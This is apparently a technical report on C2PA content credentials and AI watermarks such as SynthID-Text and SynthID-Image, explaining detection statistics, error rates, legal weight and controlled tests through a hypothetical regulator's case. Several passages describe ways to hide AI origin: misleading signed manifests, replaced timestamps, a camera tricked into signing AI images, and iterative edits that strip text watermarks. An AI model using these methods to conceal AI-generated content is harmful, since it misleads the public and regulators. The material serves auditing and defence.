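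A trusted timestamp proves that a signature existed by a certain moment, not that it was made then. Golaszewski and colleagues point out that the signed data doesn't refer to the timestamp, so someone can replace it with a new one, and validators will show the new date without a warning. If the timestamp authority is honest, the new date can only be later than the old one. Someone could therefore make a picture from July 2026, which needs neither mark nor label under Article 50, look as though it came from September, but could not use this method to make a September picture look like one from July. A manifest may also contain a signing time that the signer entered without outside confirmation, which monitors should not mistake for a trusted timestamp.

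A valid signature does not prove that the metadata is true, and C2PA doesn't claim that it does. Under C2PA's guiding principles, the specification should be used to check whether provenance data belongs to the file, has the correct form and is free from tampering, not whether the data is good or bad. The trust list likewise concerns identity. A certificate authority gets on the list by issuing certificates in the approved way, and no one examines the picture as part of that process.

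"Authentic" has two meanings here. C2PA defines authenticity as a set of facts that software can verify as untampered, whereas in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, authentic media is what a capture device recorded of real scenes, people and places. The picture of the queue is authentic in the first sense, because its manifest is intact, but not in the second. If a monitor shows residents the word "authentic", they will almost certainly understand it in the second sense.

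Nor does a missing manifest make a file human-made, since resizing can remove one and some apps never sign.

### A signed edit over an AI watermark

*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a validator can catch a signer who leaves something out. The team generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL and gave each one an invisible 256-bit watermark using Meta's Pixel Seal. They then signed every image twice, once with an accurate manifest stating that a model had created the picture and once with a misleading manifest that recorded only an edit in a photo editor and omitted `digitalSourceType`.

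All 500 images passed the cryptographic checks under both manifests, and the detector read the watermark in every one. Content Credentials Verify, a public checking site, labeled the same picture AI-generated with the accurate manifest and human-edited with the misleading one. The site reads metadata but does not look for watermarks, so it could not detect the conflict, which Nemecek and colleagues call an Integrity Clash. The conflict persisted when they compressed the images, cropped them or simulated screenshots of them before signing, and the watermark remained readable in all 1,500 copies.

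The researchers used a certificate they had issued themselves, and the site warned that it did not recognise the issuer. In C2PA's terms, the manifests were valid but not trusted. The researchers argue that a commercial certificate would remove the warning but not the contradiction. This seems right, because validation does not compare the manifest's statements with the pixels. However, getting such a certificate would tie a real company's name to the omission.

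A strict validator ought to catch another flaw in the misleading manifest. As printed, the manifest records only an edit, but version 2.3 requires an ordinary manifest to record whether the software created the file or opened an existing one. If it opened one, the manifest must refer to that file, and if that file had no manifest, the validator reports `ingredient.unknownProvenance`. A monitor that stored this code would have a record that the history starts with a file of unknown origin. This does not establish that a human made the file, but a public page may show only the edit.

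Nemecek and colleagues propose that monitors check both the manifest and the watermark and compare the results. Monitors would flag any picture that has an AI watermark but a valid manifest with no AI declaration. This procedure classified all 3,500 test images correctly. That accuracy may not hold on the open web, because the test used a single strong watermark, one team controlled both the marks and the detector, and the images included no genuine camera photographs with valid manifests. Those photographs matter most if the concern is false accusations.

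An alarm also doesn't show which of the two marks is misleading. The signer may have hidden the picture's origin. Or a photographer may have retouched a real photograph with an AI tool that watermarks every image it edits, someone may have copied the watermark onto the picture, or the detector may have made a mistake. If the regulator got this result for the town-hall picture, the sensible next step would be to ask the site for the earlier versions and ask the signer to explain how its software fills in the source field.

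### Nikon's revoked certificates

A valid signature can come from an honest but careless signer. Golaszewski and colleagues report that Adam Horshack found a way to make a Nikon Z6 III camera sign an AI-generated image. This did not require breaking the cryptography, because the camera signed the image with its own key. Nikon revoked the certificate in November 2025, according to the paper.

The researchers later submitted the image to two validators that C2PA had certified. Adobe's Inspect tool reported the signature as valid and another, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation. (The paper puts this test more than six months after the revocation, which cannot be right if its dates are, since it appeared on 23 April 2026. Either Nikon acted earlier or the interval was shorter. The disagreement between the tools does not depend on it.)

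Under the C2PA specification, a revoked certificate can still pass validation. A validator checks for revocation by querying the issuer's server, but this query is optional because it can reveal to an observer which file someone is checking. A validator that skips it must record the code `signingCredential.ocsp.skipped`, but the manifest still counts as valid. The signing software can instead query the server when it signs and attach the response. If that response was "good" and the timestamp is valid, the validator may accept the certificate without going online, even if the issuer has revoked it since.

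That rule is fair to a photographer whose honest pictures predate the revocation, but it also protects a fake signed before anyone noticed the flaw. A validator can therefore follow the specification and still report such a fake as "valid". Golaszewski and colleagues want compulsory revocation checks, and argue that downloadable lists of revoked certificates would protect privacy better than a query for each file. C2PA forbids signing software from using such lists, which it considers large and slow to download. Neither the privacy objection nor the download objection matters much for a regulator checking a few hundred files during an investigation. The regulator can turn on the online check and compare the signing date with any public notice from the manufacturer.

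### Certified products and lost manifests

C2PA addresses careless implementation through its conformance programme. C2PA (2025), a paper on Content Credentials, distinguishes the specification from the products that implement it and explains that the programme also covers the trust lists for signers and timestamp authorities. *Media Integrity and Authentication* describes the programme as verifying that signing tools, validators and certificate authorities conform.

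Golaszewski and colleagues question how much certification verifies. They say it relies largely on what companies report about themselves, that the programme sets no security requirements for validators, and that nobody examines how a product works or reads its source code. The best evidence for their view is that the two tools disagreed about the Nikon image. Their broader conclusion, that C2PA achieves none of its security goals, is harder to accept as stated, because the signatures and hashes in their examples worked as intended. The problems came from revocation, dates, unprotected bytes and inconsistent validators. They also say that the underlying cryptography is well tested, and that version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro incorporate some of their suggestions. They do not say this of version 2.4, which came out in April 2026.

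A trusted timestamp lets a validator judge the signer's certificate by the date of signing. Without a timestamp, a manifest fails validation as soon as the certificate expires. C2PA maintains that validation can work indefinitely with a trusted timestamp. But an image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State validated in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. Golaszewski and colleagues note that US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. A regulator who opens a case involving an election image should validate the image immediately and store the validation codes with it.

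C2PA provides a way to recover manifests that have been separated from their files. The signer stores a copy of the manifest in a repository and gives the picture a soft binding, meaning a watermark that points to the copy or a fingerprint that someone can look up. In the town-vote case, the resized picture on the site's page has probably lost its manifest, and this method could help recover it.

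Recovering a manifest that a site has lost gives the regulator a lead on the picture's origin, but does not show that the picture is unaltered. The manifest contains the hash of the original, which will not match a resized copy. The validator must then report a mismatch, and according to the specification it cannot determine whether somebody changed the picture or the search returned the wrong manifest. Some manifests include a signed thumbnail, and comparing it with the published picture by eye may be the quickest way to find out whether anyone has altered the content, for example by adding a person.

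### Manifests as evidence in court

If a fine is challenged in court, a judge has to decide how much the record counts as evidence. In *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI*, a July preprint, Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva (2026) try to turn technical results into legal thresholds, and they distinguish admissibility from weight. Under Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a party needs only enough evidence to support a finding that an item is what the party says it is. Rule 902 treats certain electronic records as self-authenticating. Courts assess weight separately, and Swedish courts, for example, evaluate evidence freely.

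The paper proposes a likelihood ratio of at least 10 for admissibility, a threshold that no rule of evidence contains. The ratio compares how probable the evidence is if a claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. A ratio of 10 raises a claim's probability from 50% to about 91%, but a claim that starts at 10% reaches only about 53%.

One study tested a manifest, three watermarks and a combined score on 12,000 AI-generated items. Manifest checks recognised 99.8% of the untouched files, but none that had been compressed, cropped or re-encoded as a social platform would do. The combined score recognised 92% of those altered files. The study's advice to collect several kinds of evidence is sound.

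Their formula for courts does not work, however. It combines scores between 0 and 1 for the manifest (*m*), the watermark (*w*) and an attestation that an approved model produced the file (*a*):

L = 1 − (1 − 0.6*m*)(1 − 0.3*w*)(1 − 0.1*a*)

The procedure then takes L/(1 − L) as the likelihood ratio. With three perfect scores, L is 0.748 and the ratio is about 3. A flawless manifest alone gives a ratio of 1.5. No evidence could reach the threshold of 10, yet the paper lists its combined system as meeting it for files that have been through a social platform, so a regulator should not use these numbers.

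The likelihood ratio is still useful because a court has to name the claim before it can apply the ratio. If the claim is that Example Imaging's key signed this file, the ratio is very large, because a valid signature is very likely if the claim is true and nearly impossible if it is false. The ratio for the signature check is close to 1 if the claim is that a picture is a genuine photograph and the manifest mentions only an edit, because a signer who conceals an AI origin gets a manifest that validates exactly as well as an honest signer's. The court then learns almost nothing from the check, and any weight the manifest has on that question comes from what the court knows about the signer.

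Stolen keys would lower even this enormous ratio. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva left them out of their tests, reasoning that cryptography cannot defend against them without a separate revocation system. A court that relied on the town-hall manifest would therefore need a witness from Example Imaging to explain who had access to the key in September 2026 and what the app does to a picture before signing it.

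## What a watermark score proves

The regulator's copy of the town-vote article is pasted text, so a watermark is the only mark it could still contain. What a query for that watermark proves depends on how the signal gets into the wording. The best-documented method is SynthID-Text, which Google has used in its Gemini chatbot since 2024. According to *Watermarks Without Verification*, Anthropic based the watermark in its newer Claude models on the same approach. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See et al., 2024) explains how SynthID-Text works.

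### A tournament between words

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. SynthID-Text changes only how the software draws the token. The software combines a secret key with the four preceding tokens to produce a number called a seed, and uses the seed to give each token a score of 0 or 1. The scores look like coin flips, but anyone with the key can recompute them exactly.

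The software then draws several candidates from the model's probabilities, so a likely token may appear more than once, and pairs them off. The candidate with the higher score in each pair advances, and ties are broken at random. The winners are paired again and compared on a new set of scores, until the last one left becomes the next token. Three rounds need eight candidates. Dathathri and colleagues mostly used 30 rounds, which would need over a billion. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) sets out an equivalent calculation that adjusts the probabilities once per round, so the software doesn't have to draw them all.

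Suppose the article so far ends with "residents will decide whether to" and the model rates "build" and "fund" as equally likely to come next. If the key gives "fund" a 1 and "build" a 0 in the first round, "fund" wins whenever the two meet in that round. The scores depend on the preceding tokens, so they change within a few words, and "fund" has no lasting advantage that a reader could notice.

The detector needs the text and the key, but not the model. It recomputes the scores of the tokens in the text and averages them across every token and every round. The average should be about 1/2 for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

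Later rounds leave a weaker signal because earlier ones have used up some of the available choice. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) explains that an average giving more weight to early rounds therefore finds more marked text than a plain average at the same false-positive rate. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* reports that the plain average does nearly as well, especially when the model's settings make its choices more random. The plain average is also more practical for a regulator because a formula describes how it behaves on unmarked text. The weighted average has no such formula, so its error rate has to be estimated from samples or simulation.

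### What the detector tests

Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, state the two hypotheses precisely:

- H₁: the text contains this provider's active watermark, under a declared configuration.
- H₀: it does not.

The configuration includes the model version, the detector version and the key in use at the time. H₀ covers human writing and any AI text that never had this mark or has lost it, so rejecting H₁ does not show that a person wrote the article.

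Accepting H₁ does not show that the system was the author, either. Anthropic acknowledges that text a person wrote and Claude then edited also carries the watermark, so a detector might find a mark even if the system only corrected the article's grammar.

Detectors often report a p-value, which Susser and colleagues define as the probability of observing the content if it was generated without a watermark. People easily mistake this for the probability that the text has no watermark. Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 articles, of which 100 are watermarked, using a detector that finds 70 of the 100 and has a false-positive rate of 1%. It will also flag about 99 of the 9,900 unmarked articles, so most of its alarms will be false. Running several providers' detectors produces more false alarms, because each additional test is another chance of a false match. Delbianco and colleagues say an audit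 policy must specify in advance how to correct for repeated queries.

Designers can calculate a false-positive rate only because the watermark uses a secret key. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) note in *Watermarks in the Sand* that a random key lets designers limit the rate without assuming anything about how people write. But the limit is an average over possible keys. Once the provider has chosen its key, a given human sentence gets the same score every time, so running the detector again cannot reveal a false positive.

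Susser and colleagues would rather use watermarks to measure how much synthetic content is in circulation than to judge single items, much as epidemiologists test wastewater. If the error rates are known, a monitor can calculate the share of items that are marked from the share that are flagged. Suppose a detector flags 8% of all local news articles, finds 71% of marked ones and wrongly flags 1% of unmarked ones. The marked share is then (8 − 1)/(71 − 1), or 10%, although the monitor cannot be sure about any particular article. The 71% would have to reflect the editing that articles undergo before publication, which is hard to measure.

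### Why predictable text carries little signal

The tournament can influence the wording only when the candidates differ. Delbianco and colleagues measure this with the collision probability *C*, the chance that two independent draws from the model's next-token probabilities give the same token. *C* is the sum of the squared token probabilities, so it is 0.5 when only two tokens are possible and equally likely, and 1 when one token is certain.

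Take a tournament with one round and two candidates. With probability *C* they are the same token, so there is nothing to choose and the winner's score is 1 half the time. With probability 1 − *C* they differ, and the winner scores 1 unless both candidates have a 0, which leaves a chance of 3/4. The winner's average score is therefore *C*/2 + 3(1 − *C*)/4, which simplifies to 1/2 + ε, where

ε = (1 − *C*)/4

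This ε is the bias that the detector has to find. It is 0.125 when two tokens are equally likely, but only 0.045 when one has a probability of 90% and the other 10%. It is zero when the next token is certain. An article with the full names of councillors, the date of the vote and the official wording of the question contains many nearly certain tokens, which add almost no bias. Computer code also contains many such tokens.

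### A worked example with 200 tokens

Delbianco and colleagues reject H₀ if the average score is above

1/2 + √(ln(1/α)/(2*n*))

Here *n* is the number of scores and α is the highest false-positive rate the detector may have. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded scores is likely to stray from its expected value.

With 200 scored tokens, a false-positive rate of at most 1%, and *C* = 0.5 throughout, the threshold is about 0.607. Marked text averages 0.625, so a typical marked passage passes by a small margin. Under this model, about 30% of marked passages would fall below the threshold by chance alone.

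Now suppose an editor at the site replaces 5% of the tokens. Each score depends on five tokens, the one it belongs to and the four that set the seed, and it loses its bias if any of them changes. If an editor who doesn't know the key replaces each token independently with probability δ, and *h* preceding tokens set the seed, the share of scores that survive is

(1 − δ)^(*h* + 1)

With δ = 0.05 and *h* = 4, about 77% survive. The average falls to 0.5 + 0.125 × 0.774, or about 0.597, and the passage fails the test. With 400 scored tokens and the same rate of editing, the average is still about 0.597, but the passage passes because the threshold drops to about 0.576. The threshold is lower because an average of more scores varies less by chance.

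The failure at 200 tokens is partly due to a conservative threshold. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any scores between 0 and 1, so it is stricter than necessary for scores that behave like coin flips. At a threshold of 0.607, the actual false-positive rate in this model is about 0.1%. A normal approximation, which Delbianco and colleagues use elsewhere, would put the threshold for a 1% rate at about 0.582, and the edited passage would pass. Two detectors could both have a guaranteed false-positive rate of at most 1% and return opposite verdicts on the same article, so a regulator should ask how the provider set its threshold.

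This simplified model has a single round. SynthID-Text uses many rounds per token, some more informative than others, and *C* changes from word to word. The example shows why length, predictability and editing matter, but not how many tokens a real detector needs.

A provider that also wants to limit missed marks needs longer texts. For a miss rate of at most β, Delbianco and colleagues show that the following length is enough:

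*n* ≥ (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))² / (2ε²(1 − δ)^(2(*h* + 1)))

With the same numbers and β = 5%, the required length is about 480 scores for unedited text and about 800 after the editor's changes. If the bias is half as large, the required length quadruples.

The formula squares the share of scores that survive because the detector cannot distinguish them from the damaged ones and averages them all together. If 77% of the scores survive, the evidence therefore falls to about 60% of its original strength (0.77 squared). A provider might easily assume that 77% of the evidence remains. In the simulation, that assumption put the tolerable replacement rate for a text with 4,000 scores at 36%, when the true limit was 20%. A regulator could check a provider's robustness claim for this error with the editing tests that the Code already requires.

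The survival formula covers only independent replacements that leave the text's length unchanged. If someone inserts or deletes words, paraphrases a passage or has it translated, the provider has to measure how much of the watermark survives.

### How much of the article is marked

An average over the whole article also doesn't show where the signal is. The writer may have typed the background on the town's finances and had a system draft only the section on the arguments for and against. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calculates a minimum share of tokens that still carry the signal, for the whole document or for any part of it.

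They tried this on a technical review with 5,454 tokens, including 2,095 in AI-generated sections that had later been lightly edited. The method detected the watermark in the document and estimated the minimum share of AI-generated text in selected passages. This minimum can be well below the actual share, because a generated token loses its signal when the words before it are edited.

The usual guarantee fails if a regulator looks at the scores, picks the most suspicious paragraph and tests only that one, since some paragraph will score high by chance. The minimum shares in He et al. hold for every possible selection at once, so the regulator could choose passages after seeing the results. He et al. also count each sequence of four preceding tokens only once. Otherwise, scores that were high by chance would count ten times in an article that repeated the official ballot question ten times.

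### Supported, not supported or inconclusive

A single threshold classifies every text as watermarked or unwatermarked, even when the evidence is too weak to support either verdict. Delbianco and colleagues propose a third verdict, "inconclusive", and separate limits on false attribution (reporting a watermark that is not there) and false exclusion (ruling out a watermark that is there). They would normally set a stricter limit on false attribution, because a false accusation does more harm.

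Their method, conformal prediction, compares the article with texts whose origin the tester knows. Suppose an authority has 999 unmarked and 999 marked texts of similar length and language, and allows 1% false attribution and 10% false exclusion. If four of the unmarked texts score at least as high as the article, the p-value for "unmarked" is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.5%. That is below the 1% limit, so the authority rules out "unmarked". If 299 of the marked texts score no higher than the article, the p-value for "marked" is 30%, well above the 10% limit, so "marked" remains possible. The authority therefore concludes that the evidence supports the article being marked.

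| What remains possible | Verdict | What the regulator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Only "marked" | Supported | The text probably comes from a process that applied this provider's mark; who wrote or approved the article is still open |
| Only "unmarked" | Not supported | Nothing about human authorship or the use of other AI systems |
| Both | Inconclusive | The text is too short, too predictable or too heavily edited |
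| Neither | Inconclusive, with a warning | The score is unusual for both groups; check for a wrong version, an attack or a change in the kind of text |

(The word "probably" in the first row depends on how common marked articles are, which the method does not estimate.)

The error limits depend on exchangeability, the assumption that the disputed article is like one more random draw from the marked or unmarked comparison texts, so that nobody could tell from the scores which text was the new one. A model update, a new key or editing can break this assumption. The limits are also averages over many possible sets of comparison texts. In the simulation, which used 500 texts of each kind, the false-attribution rate averaged about 1% but varied between sets with a standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points. With fewer than 99 unmarked texts, the p-value for "unmarked" can never fall to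 the stricter limit of 1%, so the method could never report a watermark as supported.

Delbianco and colleagues tested the method on artificial token sequences with a one-round tournament. When the comparison texts matched the tested ones, both error rates stayed close to their limits. At 1,600 scores, editing made the method less decisive but not much less accurate. The share of marked texts reported as "supported" fell from 88% without edits to 3% when 40% of the tokens had changed, and nearly all the rest were "inconclusive". With 10% of tokens replaced, the share rose from 24% at 200 tokens to 90% at 3,200. About two-thirds were inconclusive at 200 tokens, the length above which the Code requires a watermark.

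The error rate was much higher when the comparison texts didn't match the text being tested. When 15% of a text's tokens had changed but the comparison texts were unedited, the method wrongly excluded between 80% and nearly 100% of marked texts, instead of 10%, and returned "not supported" with no sign that anything was wrong.

In practice, the regulator doesn't know how much the news site edited the article, so it can't tell which comparison texts match. It could repeat the calculation for several plausible amounts of editing and treat the result as inconclusive if the verdict changes. A wrong estimate of the editing is less likely to undermine a "supported" verdict than a "not supported" one, because replacing words in an unmarked text leaves it unmarked and barely changes its score.

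The simulation confirms the formulas but not the performance of any product. Its artificial text lacks the structure of natural language. The same process generated the comparison and test texts, which guaranteed exchangeability except where the researchers deliberately broke it.

### A certificate for the detector and a report for each query

Delbianco and colleagues propose that each provider issue a robustness certificate before launch so that such verdicts can be checked. The certificate would name the system and detector versions and the languages, text lengths and subjects tested, and list the error rates and failures for each kind of edit. It would also state how predictable the test texts were. In the simulation, two groups of texts had the same length and editing rate, but the method returned "inconclusive" for 5% of the less predictable group and 52% of the more predictable one.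 The certificate would have no official status under EU law.

Each query would produce a signed report. Besides the details the Code already requires, the report would contain the raw score, both p-values, the error limits, the number of comparison texts, the key period tested and the verdict. It would also record whether the text falls within the conditions the certificate covers. With this information, a regulator could explain months later why the detector returned its verdict. The report must not present the score or the p-value as the probability that AI wrote the text.

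Providers may have little reason to make their text detectors more reliable, though. The Code lets them restrict access to the detectors while these remain unreliable, and Delbianco and colleagues point out that reliability depends partly on the provider's own choices.

### What theory rules out

Zhang and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, nobody can build a strong watermark, meaning one that an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove without making the output noticeably worse. The first assumption is that the attacker can judge whether a changed text is still a good response to the original prompt. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that preserve quality often enough and, after many repetitions, can reach a wide range of other good responses.

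Under these assumptions, an attacker can remove the watermark by making a small change, keeping it if the quality holds, and repeating. Marked texts can make up only a small part of all good responses, since otherwise the detector would produce too many false positives. After enough steps, the text is almost certainly no longer marked. The attacker doesn't need the key or even need to know which watermark the provider uses.

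The theorem still allows weak watermarks, which survive only specified changes such as copying or a limited number of edits. These can catch people who don't try to hide anything. The attack preserves quality but not necessarily meaning, so it may turn a student's essay into a different one that would get the same grade. It is less useful to a news site that needs its article to keep the same facts and quotations. The theorem's assumptions can fail when a prompt has only one good answer, but a watermark is impossible there too. The theorem doesn't cover forgery. For a regulator, it mainly weakens the evidence from finding no watermark, because a determined person can produce an unmarked text of the same quality.

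Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derive a limit for detectors of any kind. They measure a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen AI text above a randomly chosen human one, with ties counted as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. If TV is the total variation distance between the two kinds of text, the limit is

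AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to the same set of texts. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text. At a distance of 0.5 the best possible AUROC is 0.875, and at 0.1 it is about 0.6.

The inequality is a theorem, but the prediction that detection will get harder also assumes that better models write text closer to human text. Sadasivan and colleagues found support for this assumption in small artificial models and in four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, using a much simplified vocabulary. They acknowledge that the true distance between model and human text is extremely hard to estimate.

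*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) replies that more text can overcome a small distance. If the two sources differ at all, the distance between the collections approaches 1 as the detector gets more independent samples from one of them. This helps someone studying an account with thousands of posts more than a regulator who has only one article.

The limit is a bigger problem for style classifiers than for watermarks, because watermarking adds a difference between marked and unmarked text. Delbianco and colleagues observe that editing can remove this difference, and that a provider can make it only so large without reducing the text's quality.

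### Keys that identify customers

*MirrorMark* (2026) classifies the published version of SynthID-Text as a zero-bit watermark, which contains no message, so the detector can only check whether the signal is present. A multi-bit watermark also carries a short message, called a payload, that the detector can read. *SAEMark* (2025) treats a user's identifier as one possible payload.

A provider can also identify a customer without a payload by giving each customer a separate key, running the detector on a text with every key, and seeing which one produces a high score. The text would contain only an ordinary zero-bit watermark. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) tested this idea with 100,000 users. The method identified the source of an unaltered marked text half the time, with a false-positive rate of one in a million. At that scale, it never attributed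 a flagged text to the wrong user, because the threshold was so high.

The high threshold is needed because every additional key is another chance of a false match. Testing 100,000 keys, each with a 1% false-match rate, would produce about 1,000 matches for a text that nobody had marked. To keep the overall rate at 1%, the provider would have to lower the rate for each key to one in ten million. In the worked example, this raises the threshold for 200 tokens from 0.607 to about 0.70, far above the average of 0.625 for marked text. A typical unedited marked passage would need more than 500 scored tokens to pass, compared with about 150 for a single key. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) also notes that tracing a user may take more text than detecting the mark, and may fail if too much of the mark is gone.

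Separate keys could also distinguish kinds of use. *Token-Level Attribution of Multi-Mode LLM Watermarks* (2026) considers a provider with one key for polishing a person's draft and another for writing from scratch, and tries to identify which key, if any, applies to each token of a mixed document. In the town-vote case, this could help the regulator judge whether the system had only corrected the article, in which case the provider may not have had to mark it. The keys would not show whether anyone at the site reviewed the article before publication.

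Nobody outside the company can tell from the text whether a provider uses one shared watermark key or a separate key for each customer. Anthropic says that its watermark contains no identifying information and cannot be traced to a person, organisation or conversation, but some users suspect that it can be. *Watermarks Without Verification* concludes that no external test can settle the dispute, because the two arrangements look the same from outside. An authority would have to inspect the provider's records of how many keys exist, who holds them and whether each belongs to a particular customer.

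## What controlled tests of watermark detectors have found

The formulas for watermark scores suggest that 200 tokens is a small sample for a detector, but Delbianco and colleagues checked them only on artificial token sequences. Researchers at Case Western Reserve University tested real text for *Watermarks Without Verification*. They could not use Gemini or Claude, because outsiders cannot switch off the watermark in those systems for a fair comparison, so they added Google's published SynthID-Text software to two models that anyone can download, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

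### SynthID-Text on two open models

The researchers had each model answer 500 open-ended prompts three times. The first answer had a watermark. The second used the same random seed (the starting number that fixes a program's random choices) but no watermark, so any difference between the two came from the watermark. The third, the control, had no watermark and a different seed. Two ordinary answers to the same prompt differ anyway, so a watermark does little harm if it changes the text no more than a new seed does. The researchers repeated the procedure with 364 programming problems and ten attempts at each.

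They then set the detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the unmarked outputs, with a separate threshold for each length.

| | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Marked prose found at 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
| Marked prose found at 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |
| AUROC, prose at full length | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| AUROC, code at full length | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The detector did little better on code than guessing, which would give an AUROC of 0.5. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark, so no detector could tell those apart. The programs were also short, and on Gemma fewer than one in a hundred reached 200 tokens. The researchers assume that the legal duty to make outputs detectable applies equally to code and prose, but the Commission's Guidelines exclude source code. The result therefore matters less for compliance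 than for tracing a program to the system that wrote it.

The watermark had little effect on quality. On prose, it changed perplexity (how poorly another language model predicts the text) by 0.3% on each model, while a new seed changed it by up to 1.5%. A third model, used as a judge, rated most pairs of answers as ties. On code, the share of programs that passed their tests was about the same on Gemma, at 61.8% with the watermark and 61.4% without. On Llama it fell from 63.8% to 60.7%, a small loss but probably a real one, since the control showed no similar change.

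All the prompts were in English. The detector used a plain average of the scores, although Google's released software also includes a trained detector that might find more watermarks. The results also don't show how strongly Google or Anthropic applies the watermark in its own products.

Google had run a much larger test for its 2024 paper on SynthID-Text, using nearly 20 million live Gemini responses. *Watermarks Without Verification* notes that the company found no difference in user feedback between marked and unmarked responses. But the test measured quality, so regulators can't use it to judge how often the detector is right. Google also ran the test alone and published only aggregate results. It used a setting that leaves each individual response as probable as it would have been without the watermark, so equal quality was mathematically expected.

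### The same watermark in eleven languages

*Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher detection rates for SynthID-Text at similar lengths. The study tested six watermarks on three families of open models in eleven languages, with 500 pairs of marked and unmarked texts for each combination. The texts had at most 200 tokens, and the threshold again allowed 1% false positives.

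They ran every test in two versions. In the first, base models, which only continue a text, completed the same sentences translated into each language. The detector found at least 99% of SynthID-Text's marked texts in every language. In the second, models trained to follow instructions answered prompts written by native speakers, which is closer to how people use a chatbot. Average detection across the languages was 94% on Qwen, 91% on Mistral and 60% on Gemma, with a low of 42% in Gemma's worst language.

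Nemecek and colleagues attribute the drop to higher entropy, meaning that the instruction-tuned models' wording was less predictable. This is hard to accept because, as they say elsewhere in the paper, less predictable wording gives a watermark more choices to influence. It seems more likely that instruction tuning made the wording more predictable. They also found that SynthID-Text changed the base models' text more than most of the other watermarks did, and changed the text least where detection was weak. Part of the gap between 39% and 94% may therefore come from how strongly the watermark acted on each model. A regulator can't apply one model's detection rate to another.

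No language always had the worst results. One combination of watermark and model yielded 82% detection in Hindi and 17% in English. The gaps tended to follow language families, although the test included only one language from each of six of the eight families.

Detection also depended on the threshold. With one threshold for all languages, the detector for another watermark, Unigram, found none of the marked texts from the base version of Gemma, even though marked texts nearly always scored higher than unmarked ones (average AUROC 0.986). Some unmarked outputs had drifted into the wrong language and scored so high that they raised the threshold above the marked texts' scores. When the researchers removed those outputs, detection rose to 99%. An authority that gets no detections from a provider's system should therefore check the threshold before concluding that the provider isn't marking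 its outputs.

A threshold shared across languages can also be unfair to people who write in one of them. When Nemecek and colleagues set a separate threshold for Arabic at a 1% false-positive rate, SynthID-Text's detection rate on the instruction-tuned Gemma fell by 12 percentage points. The new threshold must have been higher, so the shared one had flagged more than 1% of unmarked Arabic texts. A provider could truthfully report an overall false-positive rate of 1% while Arabic writers faced a higher one.

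### Why images carry a stronger signal

In the town-vote case, the regulator has a better chance of detecting a watermark in the picture than in the article. A 200-token passage offers at most 200 choices of token, and grammar or the facts determine many of them. A 512-by-512-pixel image has more than 780,000 colour values, and software can change nearly all of them slightly without anyone noticing. It can also spread the same signal over the whole picture, so that enough remains to detect if part of it is lost.

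*SynthID-Image* describes Google's image watermark, which one neural network adds to a finished picture and another detects. Google trains both networks on altered images so that the watermark can still be detected after alteration. The paper tests SynthID-O, a version that Google supplies to partners. Google marked 10,000 photographs and applied 30 kinds of ordinary alteration, including compression, rotation, filters and added text. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector found 99.98% of the marked images when the strength of each alteration varied at random, and 99.72% when each alteration was at its strongest.

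The table shows detection at the strongest settings, with the range for the seven other watermarks in the test.

| Alteration | SynthID-O | Seven other watermarks |
|---|---|---|
| Colour changes | 100% | 66% to 99.8% |
| Noise | 99.96% | 81% to 100% |
| Added text or logos | 100% | 99% to 100% |
| Loss of quality, as in compression | 99.99% | 76% to 100% |
| Geometric changes, such as rotation | 99.97% | 15% to 76% |
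| Several changes combined | 98.06% | 4% to 56% |

The last row is probably the most relevant to a picture that has passed through a website or a phone. A screenshot may resize, crop and re-encode an image at once. In the study that paired misleading manifests with AI watermarks, the detector still read Meta's Pixel Seal in every simulated screenshot, so SynthID-O is not the only watermark that can survive one.

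Google chose the alterations and ran the test itself, on a different version from the one in its products. Google may also deliberately leave some pictures unmarked. *SynthID-Image* lists nearly uniform images among those a provider can choose not to watermark, because they have little detail in which to hide a signal. If the site had illustrated its article with a plain logo, the regulator could conclude less from a negative result than it can for the picture of the queue outside the town hall.

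Reading a message in the watermark is harder than finding the watermark. SynthID-O can hold 136 bits, which could, for example, show which of several companies using the same technology made a picture. At the strongest settings, the decoder read 98.07% of the bits correctly, so on average two or three of the 136 were wrong. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to add redundant bits so that the decoder can correct errors. This leaves less room for the message. A regulator may therefore be able to detect the watermark in an altered picture but not read which company it belongs to.

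Cao and colleagues also distinguish ordinary processing from deliberate removal, and the rates above cover only ordinary processing. *Beyond AI-Generated Labels* cites research in which deliberate attacks erased up to 99% of a watermark's signal.

### Marked passages in longer documents

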